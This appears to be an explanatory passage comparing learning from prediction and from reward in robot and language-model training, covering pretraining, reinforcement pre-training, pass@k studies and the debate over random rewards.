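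Learning with and without reward is harder to inspect when developers mix the two. In *π∗0.6* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence trained robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes, using demonstrations, human corrections during the robots' own attempts, and rewards. This more than doubled the number of tasks the robots completed in a given time on some of the harder jobs, and roughly halved their failures. The corrections also showed the robots what to do, so reward alone does not explain these gains. Reward also played a part in the first stage, pre-training, which according to the conference version, Amin (2026), uses estimates of how good an action was. The network learns to predict actions labelled by how good they were, and the robot can then use the label to get good actions from it.

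Physical Intelligence later trained a single model, π0.7, partly on demonstrations labelled for quality and speed. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports the company's claim that this model matches the earlier reward-trained specialists at laundry, espresso and boxes. The labels let the developers use slow or failed attempts that they might otherwise have thrown away. They grade behaviour, though they don't reward the model for its own actions, and changing them would change how the model acts when somebody asks for its best work. Even a model trained by ordinary imitation may depend on such grading if people select its demonstrations.

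## Language models trained by prediction and then by reward

Some robot developers combine imitation, correction and reward so closely that it is hard to tell which produced a given skill. Developers of language models usually keep prediction and reward more separate. The model first learns to predict existing text, a stage called pretraining, and later learns from rewards for text it has written itself. The learning rule for pretraining includes no reward, so that stage does not depend on it. Researchers still disagree about what the second stage adds.

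### The two learning rules

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Pretraining adjusts the model to lower the average negative log-probability of the tokens that really come next:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t and T is the number of tokens. Suppose the text is "the ball rolled off the table" and the model, after reading all but the last word, gives "table" a probability of 0.5 and "chair" 0.2. The loss for this token is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. The target is 1 for "table" and 0 for everything else, so the rule raises the score for "table" in proportion to 0.5 and lowers the score for "chair" in proportion to 0.2. This is a correction, like the one that improves the robot's map in the charger example.

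In the second stage, the model writes a whole response y to a prompt, and a person or a program grades it. For a maths problem, the program might give a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training tries to raise the average reward, and the simplest rule for doing so is

change = learning rate × r × ∇log P(y)

where ∇log P(y) is the direction of adjustment that raises the log-probability of that response fastest. The model therefore becomes more likely to repeat a response in proportion to the reward it earned.

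A common version has the model answer the same question several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the difference is +0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, just as the robot's values stayed at 0 when the charger never worked.

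### Calling each correct prediction a reward

A reward theorist could rewrite the first rule in the form of the second. Treat the token in the text as the model's action and give it a reward of 1. The reward rule then becomes

change = learning rate × 1 × ∇log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is exactly the pretraining rule for that token. The algebra is sound, but the reward is 1 for every token in every text, so it cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one. Changing it to 5 would only make the steps larger. Everything the model learns comes from which token appears in the text, and the "action" was a human author's choice.

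The two rules behave differently once the model has to choose the token itself. Suppose it samples a token and gets a reward of 1 only if that token matches the text. If p is the probability it gives to the right token, it earns the reward a fraction p of the time, so the average change is

learning rate × p × ∇log p

If a model is rewarded only for guessing the right token, its average update points in the same direction as the pretraining update but is only p times as large, where p is the probability the model gives that token. When p is 0.01, the model needs about 100 guesses to get one reward. An untrained model that gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would need about 50,000 guesses, whereas pretraining uses the right token the first time it appears.

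During pretraining, the model's predictions also have no effect on the text it sees next. If it predicts the wrong next line of a proof, the text still continues with the correct line, and the model predicts what follows from that. When it writes its own proof, the wrong line stays, and errors can build up as they do in robots trained only by imitation. A reward for the finished proof takes those errors into account.

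### Putting reward into pretraining

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried to join the stages by making next-token prediction a reward task. Their model reads the beginning of a text, writes out some reasoning and then predicts what comes next. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. It makes eight attempts at each position, and the reward strengthens the reasoning that led to correct predictions. Pretraining uses the right token to compute a correction, while this method uses it only to grade each attempt, so the model learns from the same text by reward.

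The researchers started with a model that had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and could already reason in writing. They trained it further on 4,428 competition maths problems with their solutions, leaving out tokens that were easy to predict. The table gives the percentage of tokens the model predicted correctly in other texts of the same kind.

| Model and method | Easy tokens | Medium tokens | Hard tokens |
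|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, predicting directly | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| Reward-trained model, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

Reward training raised accuracy on easy tokens from 3.31% to 45.11%, but most of that gain only brought the reasoning method up to the original model's accuracy without reasoning. The net gain over the original model was between three and four percentage points, enough to match a model more than twice the size. Accuracy kept improving as the researchers used more computing power.

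The researchers also trained a copy of the model by ordinary prediction on the same text for comparison. The original model scored 51.2 on a separate set of questions. The reward-trained copy scored 56.3, and the copy with more prediction training scored only 10.7. That copy had probably learned to imitate the short, finished style of the written solutions and stopped working problems out at length. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how more prediction training affects a model that already reasons than of which method could build such a model from scratch. A second proposal, *RLP* (2025), also rewards reasoning that improves prediction and can use any text, including ordinary web pages.

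### What stored text cannot supply

Before these experiments, Silver and colleagues had argued that prediction could not be enough for intelligence. They wrote that prediction helps an agent understand its experience but does "not provide a principle for action selection".

A language model trained only to predict text selects whatever people would probably have written. Sampling its predictions can therefore give useful answers, but it can also give popular wrong ones. Suppose 90 of 100 texts on some question give a popular wrong answer and 10 give the right one. The model minimises its loss by assigning these answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so sampling from a perfect predictor gives the wrong answer nine times out of ten. Rewarding the model for being right could raise the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to almost 1. A user can also get better answers by asking for the kind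 an expert would give, but then the user has supplied the criterion for selecting an answer.

Their other argument is that data collected in advance may rarely contain the solution a learner needs. For example, a large record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester, and a learner can generalise from the record only imperfectly. An agent that acts for itself can try things nobody has recorded and test the parts of its knowledge that matter most for its current problem.

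Silver and Sutton, two of the paper's four authors, restated this for language models in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but doubt that it can go much beyond those abilities. In their example, a model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from spirits to mechanics by making hypotheses and running experiments.

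Their main example is AlphaProof, which learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning, using a system that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Generating a thousand times as many proofs as humans supplied is impressive, but AlphaProof did so only after learning from the human proofs.

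They also object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of an action before its results are known. For example, a model trained on experts' judgements of cake recipes they have only read cannot discover a recipe that the experts underrate. Feedback from people who have eaten the cake doesn't have this limit.

The argument supports learning from experience more strongly than it supports learning from reward. Sloman's machine also learns from experience, because it acts and records what happens, but its rule for recording uses no reward. Silver and Sutton want agents to build a model of the world that predicts the effects of actions, and such a model improves by correcting its prediction errors. They add in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience but its experience includes people.

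Silver and Sutton's own history of the field also counts somewhat against the stronger thesis of "Reward is enough". Reinforcement learning agents mastered Go, chess and many video games but did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. Systems with broader abilities came from training on human text. A defender can fairly say that no game is as rich as the environments the thesis is about.

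### Many attempts at the same problem

If stored text limits a predictor, reward training ought to take it past that limit. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

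1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. If reward training raises its success rate per attempt to 80%, that is a large improvement, but the model could already sometimes solve the problem without it.

The researchers compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts. On a hard maths competition, the original model could solve nearly every problem that the reward-trained model could.

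Reward training can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves in many attempts. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, a model has a 30% chance per attempt of solving each of 50, a 2% chance for each of another 30, and no chance for the remaining 20. Its average score is 15.6%, and with 256 attempts per problem it solves about 80 problems. Reward training might raise the chance to 80% for each of the 50 and to 20% for 15 of the 30, but lower it to zero for the other 15. The average score would rise to 43%, but the model could then solve at most 65 problems, even with unlimited attempts.

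*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the loss occurs on problems like these, which the original model solves unreliably. Training commits the model to one way of answering, and it loses the rare approach that would have worked.

A model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school maths questions. The original model gave at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved, and the reward-trained model did so for 23 of 25. Programming is a better check, because code that passes every test is seldom a guess, and it showed the same pattern. The researchers also made the reward-trained model's output more random, in case it had only become too repetitive, but it still fell behind the original model with many attempts.

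Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate reasoning written by a stronger one, did extend what the smaller model could solve. The distilled model beat the original at every number of attempts. This is learning by correction, since the text supplies the right next token. But the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had learned from reward, so reward may have helped produce the reasoning that the smaller model copied.

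*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how reward training changes the activity inside a small model. A short period of training mostly strengthened activity connected with formatting, such as breaks between steps and the marks that enclose a final answer. When the researchers added this activity directly to the original model, its accuracy under strict marking rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the level of the reward-trained model (17.5%). Accuracy changed much less when the marking ignored format, because the original model had often reached the right answer but failed to present it properly.

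In another small model, they found 29 problems that it got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts, the original model solved all 29. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original model already solved these problems fairly often, in 23.5% of single attempts on average.

### Evidence that reward adds abilities

All of this might be due to short training. When Du and colleagues trained for 2,000 more steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they consider a modest but real gain in reasoning.

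Other researchers claim more. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a study of ProRL, a longer training method, in which models reportedly came to solve two-dimensional letter puzzles that the original models did poorly on. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also reports gains from training a small model for a long time: 54.8% on logic puzzles, 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in programming. But large gains in average scores cannot settle the matter, as the 2% example shows.

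"RL Grokking Recipe" offers a cleaner test, using families of artificial problems designed to require strategies the model has not seen. After reward training in stages, a model solved every problem in one of these families. The stages matter because a model, like the robots that practise for reward, learns nothing from reward until it sometimes succeeds.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that reward could get past this obstacle by letting a model practise simple steps it sometimes gets right, which it can then combine into long solutions that the original model did not produce. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right with a probability of 0.6, it solves the whole problem with a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004, and has less than a 1% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reward training on easier problems raises the probability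 for each step to 0.95, the model solves the long problem in about 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰).

Whether this is a new ability depends partly on what "new" means. Every step was already in the model, so one can say that reward only brought out what was there. But in practice nobody could have got the full solution from the original model. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would include the right reasoning given astronomically many attempts, so anyone describing what a model "could already do" has to specify a realistic number of attempts.

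### When random rewards help

If reward training mainly strengthens what a model already tends to do, it may work even when the rewards are wrong. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced correct rewards with random ones. With random rewards, the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 percentage points on a standard test, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones.

This is a substitution test, and the result suggests that the reward shaped little of what this model learned. The model often wrote computer code while working on a maths problem, which may help explain the result. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that training with such uninformative rewards raised the share of answers using code from about 65% to over 90%. Answers with code were more often right.

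*Spurious Rewards* attributes the shift to clipping, a part of the learning rule that limits how far one update can change a probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never affects it. Random updates could therefore favour what the model already does most often.

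Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes a test in which models saw the first 60% of each question from the standard benchmark and had to reproduce the rest. The Qwen model succeeded on 54.6% of the questions and a Llama model on 3.8%. Qwen had probably seen many of the questions in pretraining, and the random rewards may have helped it recall the answers. The gains mostly disappeared on a newer benchmark, and other families of models improved little or got worse.

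*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on newly generated calculations that it could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. So on new problems, what the model learned depended on the reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), however, argues that its own training data did not overlap with what the Qwen model had already seen, and that random rewards under clipping mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

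Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on newly generated problems, so recall cannot be the whole explanation. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and a later one that had also trained on 5 billion tokens of selected, more task-focused text. Both learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

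| Version that wrote the responses | Version that learned | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical training, so the difference must come from what it had learned before. Another experiment used strings of random tokens as questions. When these included the usual instruction to solve a maths problem, one version of the model improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems in one run. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

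The average gains are much smaller than those of the best runs, but they are safer evidence. Random rewards strengthen useful behaviour in some runs and weaken it in others. Picking the best of 16 runs by test score uses information about correct answers, even though the learning rule did not.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a more mundane objection to this whole line of work. They think reward training should at least beat what the original model can do with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no extra training. If researchers test the original model with a poor prompt, almost any further training will seem to improve it.

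### Where the dispute stands

"Checking the Checkers", from October 2026, still calls the explanation for the effect of random rewards an open question. The two camps disagree less about what correct rewards add than their papers' titles suggest. Short training of small models mostly makes solutions the model could already produce more likely and easier to read, and sometimes makes rarer ones less likely. Longer training that moves from easy problems to hard ones can probably let models find solutions that were previously out of practical reach.

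The experiments covered a limited range of models and problems. The models that Yue and colleagues compared had at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the other models in this debate were smaller. Nearly all the problems had a single answer or a set of tests to pass. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale reward training, and letting a model act in an environment over many turns, might produce new abilities. Their result applies to the training methods and models of 2025 and does not establish a permanent limit on learning from reward.

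### How much each stage teaches

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared machine learning to a cake on which reward-based learning is only the cherry. He based the comparison on how much information each training signal carries, which is easy to estimate. Dong and colleagues instead argue for cherries all through the cake, meaning that reward should be used throughout training.

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 provides −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit of information, and one that it gave 0.01 provides about 6.6 bits. A grade of 1 or 0 for an entire response provides at most one bit, and only about 0.14 bits on average when the model succeeds 2% of the time. The amount of training differs too. The earlier OLMo-2 version had trained on about 3.9 trillion tokens. In their main experiment, Dong and colleagues used 1,000 steps of 256 questions, with eight responses per question, or about 2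 million rewards in total. These are different models, and companies can run reward training for much longer, but here there were about two million times as many tokens as rewards.

One bit identifying which proof is valid can be much more useful than a lot of the information in text, such as the name of a minor character in a novel. Still, a few million grades are unlikely to have taught a model most of its vocabulary, grammar and facts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence from Morris and others that reward training activates or rearranges existing knowledge more than it adds new knowledge.

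Reward can account for much of a model's practical value while accounting for little of its knowledge. People who ask a question normally want one answer, and they have no program to pick the right one out of 256. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time is therefore nearly useless to them, while one that solves it 80% of the time is valuable, even if both can produce the solution.

Similarly, the rats that explored a maze before it contained food showed what they had learned only when food gave them a reason to use it. Mao and colleagues found a close parallel in two versions of OLMo-2, which each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run of one version solved 8.5% and the best run of the other solved 55%. The two versions had learned very different amounts by prediction, but their initial scores had not shown the difference.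 Mice that had seen textures without reward also learned a rewarded task faster later.

Pretraining is very important by the measure suggested for Sloman's conjecture, which is how much later learning depends on a given piece of earlier learning. Even correct rewards did little for the earliest versions of OLMo-2 that Mao and colleagues tested. Correct rewards began to work later in pretraining, and random rewards produced large gains only after the model had started training on the selected text.

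### Text that reward has already shaped

The learning rule in pretraining has no reward, but the training text comes from people who learn from reward. The salesperson in Silver and colleagues' example learned which words increase sales, and a politician learns which ones win votes. A model that learns to predict their words picks up the results of that learning without receiving those rewards itself. It also learns from textbooks, which preserve methods that worked, and from code that programmers usually fixed before sharing.

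Developers also select the text they train on. The text that made OLMo-2 so much more responsive was a mixture they had chosen for its quality and its relevance to particular tasks. They graded the text before training the model on it, as people do when they select demonstrations for a robot.

Pretraining is still not based on reward. The model receives no reward for the persuasiveness of a speech in its training text, just as an animal receives none for the success of the ancestors that passed on its learning mechanisms. Sloman expected learners to rely on knowledge that a culture had gathered, and language models do so to an extreme degree. But the success of pretraining does not show that such knowledge could have arisen without reward. A model can learn a proof by prediction because a mathematician once found it, perhaps after many failed attempts and with a strong wish to succeed.
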